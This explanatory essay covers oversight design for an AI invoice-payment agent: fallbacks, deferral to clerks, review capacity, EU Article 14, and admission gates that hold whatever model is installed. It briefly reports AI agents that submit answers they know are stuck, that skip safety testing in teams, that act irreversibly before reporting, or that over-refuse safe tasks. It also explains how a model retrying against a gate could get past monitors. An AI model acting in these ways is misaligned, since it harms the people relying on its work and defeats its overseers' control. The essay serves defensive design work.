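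These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). An agent that screens job applicants would normally fall under the earlier date, but one that only pays a company's invoices probably isn't high-risk.

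### Designing the switch

The agent should be able to trigger its own fallback, but the design shouldn't depend on that, because the update may have damaged its judgement. The monitor, any clerk or a change in the model's fingerprint should also be able to trigger it. Only a named person who has seen the evidence should be able to restore the agent's permissions. Restricting the agent by mistake usually wastes some staff time, but wrongly returning it to full autonomy can lead to unrecoverable financial losses.

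The conditions for restricting the agent and for restoring its autonomy also have to differ. Suppose clerks audit 50 invoices a day, and the harness restricts the agent after any day with two or more errors and lifts the restriction after the next day with fewer. A healthy agent with a 1% error rate would be restricted about once every 11 working days, while a faulty one with a 4% error rate would have a 40% chance of regaining its autonomy after a single day. The agent would switch modes often, and each switch would leave half-finished tasks to sort out.

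A stricter condition for returning prevents most of this. The owner could require the agent to pass the canary test of 198 scans, which an agent with a 4% error rate passes only about 10% of the time. But if staff repeat the test on fresh scans every day, that agent has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five days. The owner should therefore allow a new attempt only after a repair, and should count earlier failures when judging the result.

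Waymo's record shows how hard it is to know when a restriction can end. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), an internal safety committee restricted freeway driving in April after six cars entered construction zones in Phoenix, and kept the restriction until the company had put operational safeguards in place. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, and the committee restricted freeway driving again. Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones before it lets them back.

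Deploying a fix doesn't prove that it works. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's school-bus fix failed, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

The choice of fallback affects how much evidence the owner can collect. A halted agent produces none, but if the agent keeps preparing payments for approval, a clerk checks its reading of each new invoice, so the owner can measure its error rate without risking money. The owner can then restore autonomy in stages, starting with small payments to suppliers the company already knows.

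### The invoice agent and the evening deadline

Suppose the bank sends each day's payments at 8 p.m. At 3 p.m., when the agent has scheduled 600 payments, an alarm shows that the new version misreads too many invoices. The harness withdraws the agent's permission to schedule payments, retrieves the list of scheduled payments from the bank, and puts them all on hold. The old version then rereads the 600 invoices. Based on the earlier figures, the two versions will disagree on 18 to 30 of them. At five minutes each, one clerk can settle those in 90 to 150 minutes, well before 8 p.m. The company releases the other payments, and the old version handles the remaining 400 invoices. The comparison will still miss up to six invoices that both versions misread in the same way.

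If the alarm comes at seven, when all 1,000 payments are scheduled, the versions disagree on 30 to 50 invoices and the clerk can check only 12 before the deadline. Suppose a late payment costs €40. The new version is wrong in at least 80% of the disputed cases, so sending an unchecked disputed payment loses at least €320 on average. That is more than €40, so the company should hold it. At most about 1% of the undisputed payments are wrong, so sending one loses at most about €4 on average. That is less than €40, so the company should send them.

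Without the old version, the company can sort the payments only by type. Suppose 300 of the invoices are scans and account for 36 of the 40 misreadings. Paying a scanned invoice then loses €48 on average, slightly more than paying it late, while paying any other invoice loses about €2. The company should therefore hold the scans and pay the rest. If it always scheduled payments two days before they were due, holding the scans overnight would cost nothing.

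All of this assumes that somebody acts before eight. If the monitor has crashed or the clerk has gone home, the bank sends every payment that nobody has cancelled. The company can reverse this default, so that the money stays in the account, by letting the agent prepare only drafts. At a quarter to eight, a separate program releases the drafts to the bank only if the model's fingerprint matches the certified version, the monitor has reported within the past hour, and nobody has placed a hold.

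## When should a human take over, and will the handover work?

Holding back a doubtful payment only postpones the decision. A clerk then has to settle the case before the deadline, and clerks also misread invoices, get tired and run out of time. A handover makes sense when the clerk is likely to do better than the agent, and it works only if the clerk receives the case with enough time and information to settle it.

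### Comparing the agent's errors with the clerk's

The abstention threshold for the invoice agent counted a handover as a fixed cost of €6, as if clerks never made mistakes. Researchers call this approach rejection learning. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, propose learning to defer, which also counts the person's errors. For each case, the system's loss is

(1 − *s*) · loss(model) + *s* · loss(person),

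where *s* is 1 if the model hands over and 0 if it decides. In rejection learning, the person's loss is a constant. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. It would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that a system makes the fewest mistakes if it hands over whenever

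P(person right | case) ≥ P(model's best answer right | case).

To learn this rule, they give the model one extra output, "defer", and minimise

−log *q*(correct answer) − [person right] · log *q*(defer),

where *q* is the probability that the model gives to an output, and the bracket is 1 if the person got that training case right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore needs a record of the person's past decisions as well as the correct answers.

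For the invoice agent, suppose clerks misread 2% of scans. A handover is then worth −€6 − 0.02 × €400 = −€14, so the agent should pay when it is at least 95.5% sure, instead of 97.5%.

### How an update sends cases to the wrong place

A deferral rule compares a particular model with particular people, so it can become wrong when either changes. Suppose a company receives 50 faint scans and 50 handwritten invoices a day, with these illustrative error rates:

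| | Clerk | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faint scans** | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| **Handwritten invoices** | 2% | 14% | 1% |

With the old model, the best rule has the agent read the faint scans and a clerk read the handwritten invoices, which produces 2.5 errors a day. The new model has a lower average error rate, 6.5% instead of 8.5%, but if the company keeps the old rule, errors rise to 7 a day because each reader now gets the invoices that the other reads better. Giving the handwritten invoices to the agent and the faint scans to the clerk brings errors back to 2.5 a day. The owner can detect the need for this change before release by comparing the new model with the clerks on each type of canary invoice.

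Human accuracy can also shift with fatigue and other factors, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a method that tracks each expert's recent record of right and wrong decisions. Clerks also learn from experience which of the agent's readings to trust, and *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that updates should stay compatible with those expectations. A clerk who has learned that the agent never misreads faint scans will still check them least carefully after an update makes the agent worse at reading them.

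A change in the harness can invalidate the rule even when the weights stay the same. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that when its model was 80–90% confident in a response, the response was right 92% of the time. When the system instead picked the highest-scoring of 32 responses, only 78% of the picks in that confidence range were right, because picking the highest score favours responses the model has overrated. An owner who makes the agent read each invoice several times and keep the best-scoring result therefore has to set the threshold again, using the results the agent keeps.

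In a long task, the timing of the handover also matters. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) compares, at each step, the outcomes of handing over now and one step later. Waiting is useful if the next step only gathers information, but it can be disastrous if the step is irreversible. Liu and colleagues saw agents cancel a traveller's flight, find no suitable replacement, and only then report the problem, when a person could no longer restore the booking.

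### When 120 cases reach a reviewer who can handle 72

Suppose the invoice agent normally escalates 2% of its 1,000 daily invoices, or 20 a day. One reviewer can easily handle these, since six hours of work at five minutes per invoice is enough for 72. After an update, the agent escalates 12%, or 120 a day, and the backlog grows by 48 a day. After five days, 240 invoices are waiting, and a newly escalated one waits more than three days for review.

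Adding a second reviewer late doesn't clear the backlog quickly. It raises capacity to 144 cases a day, which leaves room for 24 backlog cases a day, so clearing the backlog takes another ten working days. The table assumes that 300 of the invoices are scans and that scans cause the whole increase, from 12 escalations a day to 112.

| Response | Escalations a day | Invoices left over each day |
|---|---|---|
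| Do nothing | 120 | 48 |
| Slow the agent to 600 invoices a day | 72 | 400 |
| Review the most harmful cases first | 120 | 48, but the least harmful ones |
| Stop processing scans, with no replacement | 8 | 236 |
| Give the scans to the old version | 20 | 0 |

Slowing the agent protects the reviewer but creates a much larger backlog of invoices that nobody has read. Slowing it makes sense for an hour or two, while staff prepare a fallback. Stopping all scans also leaves more work undone, since the reviewer has time for only 64 of the 300. But it prevents the misreadings that the agent would not have escalated. Giving the scans to the old version solves the capacity problem, as long as that version is still available.

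Ranking the cases by possible harm determines which invoices wait, though it doesn't shorten the queue. The harness should rank them by the amount on the purchase order, not the amount the agent read. Otherwise, an invoice for €7,100 that the agent misreads as €1,100 would go towards the back of the queue.

A surge in escalations is also one of the fastest signs of a regression. The healthy agent escalates an average of two invoices per 100 and has a 0.09% chance of escalating eight or more. If the harness checks every block of 100 invoices and raises an alarm at eight escalations, a healthy agent causes a false alarm about once in 100 working days. After the update, there is a 92% chance that the first block, a tenth of the day's invoices, triggers the alarm. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents who share work, likewise treats the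 abstention rate as an operational signal.

The owner also needs a lower limit on daily escalations, because an update can make the agent escalate too little. A healthy agent escalates eight or fewer invoices on only about one working day in 500, so the owner should investigate when that happens.

### Counting the queue as a cost

The deferral rule itself can take account of the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the cheapest policy hands a case over only when

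cost of an error × P(model wrong) > *M*(*b*),

where *M*(*b*) is the cost of the review plus the extra waiting that one more case causes when *b* cases are already in the queue. In their tests with small Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions, counting the queue saved money only when reviewers were too slow to clear it between one question and the next.

For the invoice agent, suppose the overload will last two more days and each waiting invoice costs €40 a day. One more escalation then costs €6 + 2 × €40 = €86, and the threshold for paying falls from 97.5% to about 78%. An overloaded company following this rule would let the agent pay many more doubtful invoices just after an update had made the agent's confidence unreliable. Treating the surge as an alarm and changing the fallback is safer than lowering the threshold.

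Saketos and colleagues point out that reviewers see only the cases the model hands over, so nobody checks the answers the system accepts. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy at some confidence level, it stops sending those cases to reviewers, and no later reviews can correct the estimate. Their method therefore assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far, which sends more cases to people until the reviews support a higher estimate. It also assumes that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. After an update, the owner has to discard the old reviews and start again, and the owner still needs to audit a random sample of accepted invoices to detect a later decline.

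### Do people catch the errors?

Saketos and colleagues also assume that the expert is always right. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial control rooms and aircraft. She argued that automation leaves people with the rare cases that designers couldn't automate, and takes away the daily practice that would prepare them. In *Designing for Doubt* (2026), Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian draw on her argument that people lose skill and attention when they stop doing the work.

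*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible loss of skill among doctors at four Polish medical centres. Before the centres introduced AI assistance, doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. A clerk who reads 20 invoices a day instead of 1,000 could lose skill in a similar way.

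People also need time to regain their attention. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when nothing was urgent. They needed between about 2 and 26 seconds. The deadline for a handover has to allow for the slowest drivers, so the average time is not enough to set it. A clerk taking over a case needs minutes, because it may involve an order, a contract and earlier emails that the clerk has never seen.

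People who approve many harmless requests can also start approving out of habit, without paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an approval rate of 93%. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. The share of harmful requests that users reject would be more informative.

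Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

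Watching an agent and interrupting it can work well for code, where a user can usually undo a bad edit. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions by agents on its public API were irreversible. That estimate relied on Claude's own classifications, and software engineering made up nearly half of the activity. The invoice agent's payments become irreversible every evening, so a clerk watching it may interrupt too late.

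Reviewers who approve cases out of habit miss more errors when they are overloaded. If the reviewer tries to settle all 120 cases in six hours, each one gets three minutes instead of five. Suppose 36 of them contain a misreading, and the reviewer catches only 80% of those because of the hurry, down from 95%. The number of bad payments among the reviewed cases then rises from about two a day to about seven.

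The screen's design can help a clerk catch the agent's mistakes. A clerk who sees "Approve €7,100?" may click yes out of habit. If the clerk has to type the total from the scan before seeing the agent's figure, any difference is obvious. This takes longer, so the company should reserve it for cases where a mistake would be expensive.

### Do agents ask when they should?

People can decide only the cases that reach them. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

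In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 tasks, half database queries and half software repairs. They removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each task, such as how long a "quick" pit stop lasts. The agent could ask a simulated human, which answered only questions aimed at one of these gaps. An attempt passed only if the agent resolved every gap, and a task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed.

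| Model | Database tasks solved: full information → must ask | Software tasks solved: full information → must ask | Gaps resolved by asking (database / software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% → 5.3% | 67.3% → 2.0% | 14.0% / 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% → 17.3% | 67.3% → 1.3% | 22.7% / 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% → 35.3% | 84.7% → 5.3% | 59.2% / 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% → 39.3% | 69.1% → 9.4% | 61.2% / 34.6% |

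The two OpenAI models scored the same when given full information, but when they had to ask for missing information, GPT-5.4 solved three times as many database tasks as the other. An ordinary test would not have shown this difference.

The models also asked many useless questions, with only 26% to 57% addressing a real gap, depending on the model and the type of task. When they failed, the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without detecting a gap, while Opus 4.6 often detected one. In 45% of its failures in one category, Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

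Developers have since replaced these models, and the benchmark is deliberately hard. Each task has nearly four gaps on average, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of finding each gap would still miss at least one in a third of the tasks. Most gaps also became apparent only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the description of the database tasks but no tools to explore with, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. A harness that lets the agent ask questions only at the start of a task would miss most of them.

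### A checkpoint that decides where a case goes

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian move part of the decision out of the model. Before each tool call, their software runs three checks and sends the case to a different place depending on which one fails:

1. If a required field is missing, the agent asks the user for that field and nothing else.
2. If the current state of the system is unconfirmed, the software checks it again a limited number of times. If that doesn't settle the matter, a person takes over.
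3. If the action needs approval, a separate model judges whether the user has explicitly given it. If not, the agent states what it is about to do and waits.

The test covered seven models in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel administration and server management. In 120 hazardous scenarios the agent should have stopped, and in the other 24 it had everything it needed. The models stopped in 51% to 80% of the hazardous scenarios without any special instruction, and in 88% to 91% with the checkpoint. The choice of model therefore made much less difference to safety when the checks ran outside the model.

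An instruction in the prompt was less predictable. It made GPT-4o more cautious, but the model then completed only one of 24 safe tasks, down from 19. With the checkpoint, it completed 22. These counts are small, and the test measured whether the software blocked an action, not whether a person could then finish the job.

The checkpoint mainly catches missing information and missing approval. It would miss the invoice agent's misread total, so the harness still needs its competence checks.

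### Responsibility in a team of agents

When several agents share a task, each may leave a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

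With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. In the transcripts, teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. Differences in how often teams and single agents tested their programs, found harmful results and fixed them statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

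Requiring every agent to escalate safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap. An agent that never tests the whole program has no concern to report. Naming one agent as safety lead helped more. That agent was responsible for the finished program and was allowed to change any part of it. Across the models, having a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, though the effect was uneven. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points and made it more reliable. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less clearly.

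If separate agents read, match and pay the invoices, the owner should make one of them responsible for comparing the final payment with the scanned invoice, and let it put the payment on hold. But if the agents share a model, an update can weaken that agent along with the others. Each escalation should therefore go to one named clerk, with a named deputy, instead of a shared inbox that everyone expects someone else to read.

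### What the handover message should contain

The clerk has about five minutes per case and shouldn't have to reconstruct the agent's work. For the faint scan, a usable message might look like this:

| Question | Content of the message |
|---|---|
| What has the agent done? | Matched the supplier and prepared a draft payment. It has sent no money. |
| What can staff still reverse? | Everything. Staff can delete the draft until 7:45 p.m. |
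| What is uncertain? | The total on the scan. The two items don't add up to the total that the agent read. |
| What must the clerk decide? | Enter the correct total from the attached scan, or contact the supplier. |
| What is the deadline? | 7:45 p.m. today |
| What happens if nobody answers? | The draft stays on hold and the payment will be a day late, at a cost of about €40. |

The harness should fill in the first two answers from its own logs and the bank's records, not from what the agent reports. The message leaves out the agent's figure so the figure doesn't influence the clerk. If an action may already be irreversible, the message has to begin with that.

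*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* also lets an agent offer a fixed set of answers, with a default that applies after a time limit. For a payment, that default has to be the safe state. When one person's shift ends, the next person must explicitly accept the open cases before responsibility passes to them. Without that step, a case that arrives at six can go unread because the day clerk has left and the evening clerk doesn't know about it.

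### What Article 14 requires

EU law will require human oversight for some agents. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

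Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the law divides responsibility for this between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Awareness alone doesn't give a reviewer more time or restore a lost skill. Article 14 doesn't limit reviewers' workload or set a minimum share of errors they must catch, so a company could provide a stop button and a trained clerk but still send the clerk 120 cases a day.

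Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as do the robustness rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that puts a new model into an older recruitment agent in 2028 will therefore have to determine whether the update counts as a significant change.

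## Can safety be guaranteed whatever model is installed?

Most safeguards for the invoice agent need retesting or recalibration whenever the model changes. The owner could avoid much of that work if safety rested on an admission gate, a component outside the model that every proposed action must pass before the harness carries it out. If the gate refuses an action, a fallback takes over. When the safety argument depends only on the gate and the fallback, the owner can replace the model without revising the argument.

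### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers developed this idea in the 1990s, partly because factory managers were afraid of updates. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused to install an improved production process. The last software change had stopped the whole plant, and the technician who wrote the code had left. Their *Evolving dependable real-time systems* also describes a "vendor-driven upgrade problem", in which a company that builds on bought-in components has to cope with new versions that contain bugs.

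Running three copies of the software and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. If engineers upgrade one copy, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty copies outvote the old one.

The Simplex architecture instead has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, which nobody has verified, normally runs the machine.
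- A simple, verified controller can bring the machine back to a safe condition from a known range of states.
- A monitor hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves that range.

Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the monitor rejects a command only if the command might make the system unstable. It doesn't need to check whether the command is the best one, or even a correct one. Sha set out the principle in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and he illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, change or delete items, then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list. The output is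 always correct, even if somebody replaces the fast program with a worse one.

Sha's other example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and complex, but it should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller can handle. That controller uses methods from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. In a more playful demonstration in 1995, Sha and his co-authors invited audiences to insert bugs into software that was balancing a pendulum upright. The audience could improve the pendulum's control but not make it worse.

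Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, balanced a similar pendulum with a small neural network. Every two milliseconds, their monitor calculates

*I* = **x**ᵀ*P***x**,

where **x** lists the pendulum's two angles and two speeds, and the matrix *P* describes the states from which the simple controller can recover. When *I* reaches 1, the simple controller takes over. The network gets control back only when *I* falls below 0.1, so the two don't alternate rapidly. The formula depends on the pendulum and the simple controller but not on the network, so a retrained network needs no new formula. In a test where a push made the network lose its balance, the monitor switched in time.

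The team also built a rover that drives along a corridor. To simulate an attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. Limits based on the measured distance to the walls slowed the rover where necessary, and it finished the course.

Their pendulum monitor checks only the current state, a limitation they acknowledge. A guarantee would require predicting the next state, because a single bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery. They left the prediction out to save computing time, and no such failure occurred in their experiments. An invoice agent can't leave it out because its payments become irreversible, so the gate has to judge each one before it goes out.

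### Why checking each proposal is not enough

A gate might use a statistical check, such as a verifier that scores each payment. Suppose it wrongly admits 5% of bad payments. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that this rate offers little protection if the model can try again after a refusal. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one of *k* bad proposals is

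1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The model doesn't have to be hostile, because many agents retry as a matter of course. The independence assumption matters, though. If the check's errors never coincide, the risk after ten tries is 50%, and if the check is always wrong about all ten or none, it stays at 5%.

A model update can therefore make the gate less safe without making any single proposal worse. If the old version stopped after two tries and the new one stops after ten, the risk rises from about 10% to 40%.

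Wan and colleagues' remedy is to certify a whole set of actions at once. Before each decision, the gate uses its own information to work out every action it would admit, and the model can choose only from that set. Retrying can't produce an unsafe action if the set contains none, but if it contains one, a sufficiently unlucky or hostile model will pick it. The worst-case chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal, over all possible models, therefore equals the chance that the set contains an unsafe action. This result is the first part of their main theorem, and it means no other method lets a gate guarantee a lower risk for every model.

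The second part, combined with a later result in the paper, limits the chance of any safety violation over a whole period of operation:

P(any violation) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η.

- Γ is the chance that the gate's picture of the world is ever wrong, meaning that the true situation isn't among those it considers possible.
- εₜ is the chance that, at step *t*, the gate's calculation admits an action that would be unsafe in one of those possible situations.
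- η is the chance that the safety case made at the design stage fails, for instance because the fallback doesn't work.

Suppose Γ and η are each 0.1%, and the agent makes 1,000 payments, each with an εₜ of 0.001%. The limit is then 1.2%, of which the repeated calculation contributes 1 percentage point. If the gate applies fixed rules that engineers have proved correct, every εₜ is zero and the limit falls to 0.2%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the situation and making the admission step deterministic. Simplex is the special case in which the monitor sees the complete state and applies a fixed rule to one proposal at a time, which leaves only η.

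The limit contains no term for the model, so it holds even if the model has lost an ability, tries to defeat the gate, or is replaced by the provider halfway through a task. A worse model gets more refusals and finishes less work.

However, the guarantee holds only if the model can neither bypass the gate nor loosen its rules. The gate alone should therefore hold the bank credentials. If the gate skips a check whenever the model's reported confidence is high, an update that makes the model overconfident will let more actions through unchecked. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice to plant operators, adopts a similar principle. A model's authority can shrink during an incident, but a claim of need in the model's output can't expand it. A proposal that fails one hard check is ineligible, however well it does on the others.

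The fallback must also stay safe however often the gate uses it, which is difficult when the fallback is a clerk. A bad update could overload the clerk with refused payments, so η would depend on the model. To keep the guarantee, the gate should hold each refused payment until a clerk has time to examine it, even if the company incurs some late fees.

### What a gate cannot know

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on every gate. Suppose the agent proposes to pay €7,100 from a faint scan, and the company has no purchase order to compare it with. Either the invoice is for €7,100 and paying is right, or it is for €1,100 and the model has misread it. Let α be the chance that the gate admits the payment when it is wrong, and β the chance that it refuses the payment when it is right. Let δ measure how well the gate's evidence separates the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).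 Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the evidence is the same in both situations, δ is 0, and a gate that never admits a wrong payment must refuse every correct one. If δ is 0.1 and the owner allows the gate to refuse at most 5% of correct payments, the gate will admit at least 85% of wrong ones. By the theorem, no rule that uses the same evidence can do better. The lost bank confirmation that Wang analysed has the same structure, with δ at 0.

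The owner can still avoid the dilemma by gathering better evidence, such as a purchase order, which raises δ. The owner can also exclude ambiguous cases in advance by accepting only invoices with a purchase order into the automated process. A third option is for the gate to allow only actions that are safe in both situations. For example, if the only possible totals are €1,100 and €7,100, the company owes at least €1,100 and can pay that now. When none of these works, the case has to go to the fallback.

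### A gate for the invoice agent

For language agents, the hardest part is defining a safe action. Wan and colleagues assume that somebody has already done so, and their paper contains no experiments. In payments, the company's own records make a partial definition possible. Suppose the gate reads the supplier list and the purchase orders from a database that the agent can't edit, and admits a payment only if it meets these rules:

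1. The account number is the one on file for that supplier.
2. The amount exceeds the unpaid part of an open order by no more than 2%.
3. The payment is below €10,000, and the day's total stays below a fixed limit.

After each payment, the gate reduces the unpaid part of the order. The table shows how it would treat six proposals on an order for €1,100.

| Proposed payment | What the gate does | What it should do |
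|---|---|---|
| €7,100, misread from a faint scan | Refuses | Refuse |
| €1,100 to a new account number in an email | Refuses | Refuse |
| €1,100 for an invoice the company has already paid | Refuses | Refuse |
| €1,160, including a delivery charge missing from the order | Refuses | Admit |
| €1,100, when the invoice total is €1,010 after a discount | Admits | Refuse |
| €1,100 for goods that never arrived | Admits | Refuse |

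Whatever model the company installs, this gate prevents payments to unknown accounts and payments of more than 102% of any order. It can't ensure that the company pays what it owes. A rule that compares the payment with the warehouse's delivery records would catch the error in the last row of the table, but the missed discount would still get through because €1,100 is a plausible amount.

The gate therefore limits the size of each error but not the number of errors. Suppose a quarter of the agent's misreadings produce amounts that fit the order. If the update raises misreadings from 10 to 40 invoices a day, the wrong payments that pass the gate rise from two or three a day to ten. The owner still needs competence checks and audits for these.

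Retries cause trouble even with fixed rules. If the gate reports that the limit is €1,122, the model may propose €1,122 next, and the gate will admit it. The amount then comes from the gate's message instead of the invoice. If the gate refuses an amount, the harness should send the case to a clerk rather than let the model propose another.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general gate. A language model drafts formal rules from a company's written policy, and people check them and add any that are missing. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a booking only after it has confirmed that the passenger hasn't yet flown any part of it. Before the agent uses any tool, it must write a plan, which a program called Dafny checks against the rules. During the task, a monitor blocks any tool call that would break a rule, and the plan helps the agent find another way to finish.

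With the monitor, none of four models broke a rule on 207 tasks, while the other methods complied in at most 93% of cases. The perfect score mostly follows from the design, since the monitor blocks whatever breaks a rule. Agents also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternative, which is more informative because it shows that strict enforcement doesn't have to make an agent useless.

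One of the airline rules requires a refund amount to come from the booking the agent has looked up. A similar rule would stop the invoice agent from inventing an amount but not from misreading one, because a figure of €7,100 misread from a scan still comes from the scan.

### The case for checks that judge meaning

Fixed rules also miss actions that look harmless out of context. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) imagine an agent that has to free disk space and deletes a backup folder called "active". The agent assumes the name refers to backups still in progress, but the folder holds the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

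He and Yu therefore send each proposed change to a panel of two to seven AI reviewers built on different models. Each reviewer has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto a change. None of them can carry it out. The researchers tested this on invented changes to cloud systems:

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
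| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to fixed rules, because the rules tested could use only the structured request and its labels. A rule with access to the backup records could block the deletion of the last copy. He and Yu also generated the scenarios from their own templates, and only 120 of the scenarios used for the first column were unsafe. Still, no company can write a rule for every harmful action in advance, and the reviewers caught many that the rules missed.

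In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms. Before it sets off, one layer can compare its plan with the instructions and the home's policies. A second layer can find out only later that one room is closed for a medical procedure, and a third can react to a resident stepping into the corridor only while the robot is moving. If the layers work with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three work is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2, or 97% if each is 99% reliable.

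The timing argument also applies to payments, since an order that was open in the morning may be closed by the afternoon. But the gate can handle this by rereading the records just before each payment, so the argument supports checking at several moments more than it supports three separate systems. The structure of Bensalem and colleagues' safety argument still holds after a model update, but they also concede that the probabilities have to be estimated again each time.

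### When the gate makes the same mistakes as the agent

A gate that contains a language model can regress like any other model. It can also make the same errors as the agent, which matters most when several reviewers look for the same fault. If three reviewers each miss 10% of wrong payments and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1%, or about one of the agent's 40 daily misreadings every 25 days. But if 6% of the misread scans are so faint that every model misreads them the same way, all three reviewers miss at least that 6%, or more than two a day. Adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind won't help with those scans. Bensalem and colleagues' lower bound doesn't have this weakness, because their layers check different things and the bound holds even if the layers fail together.

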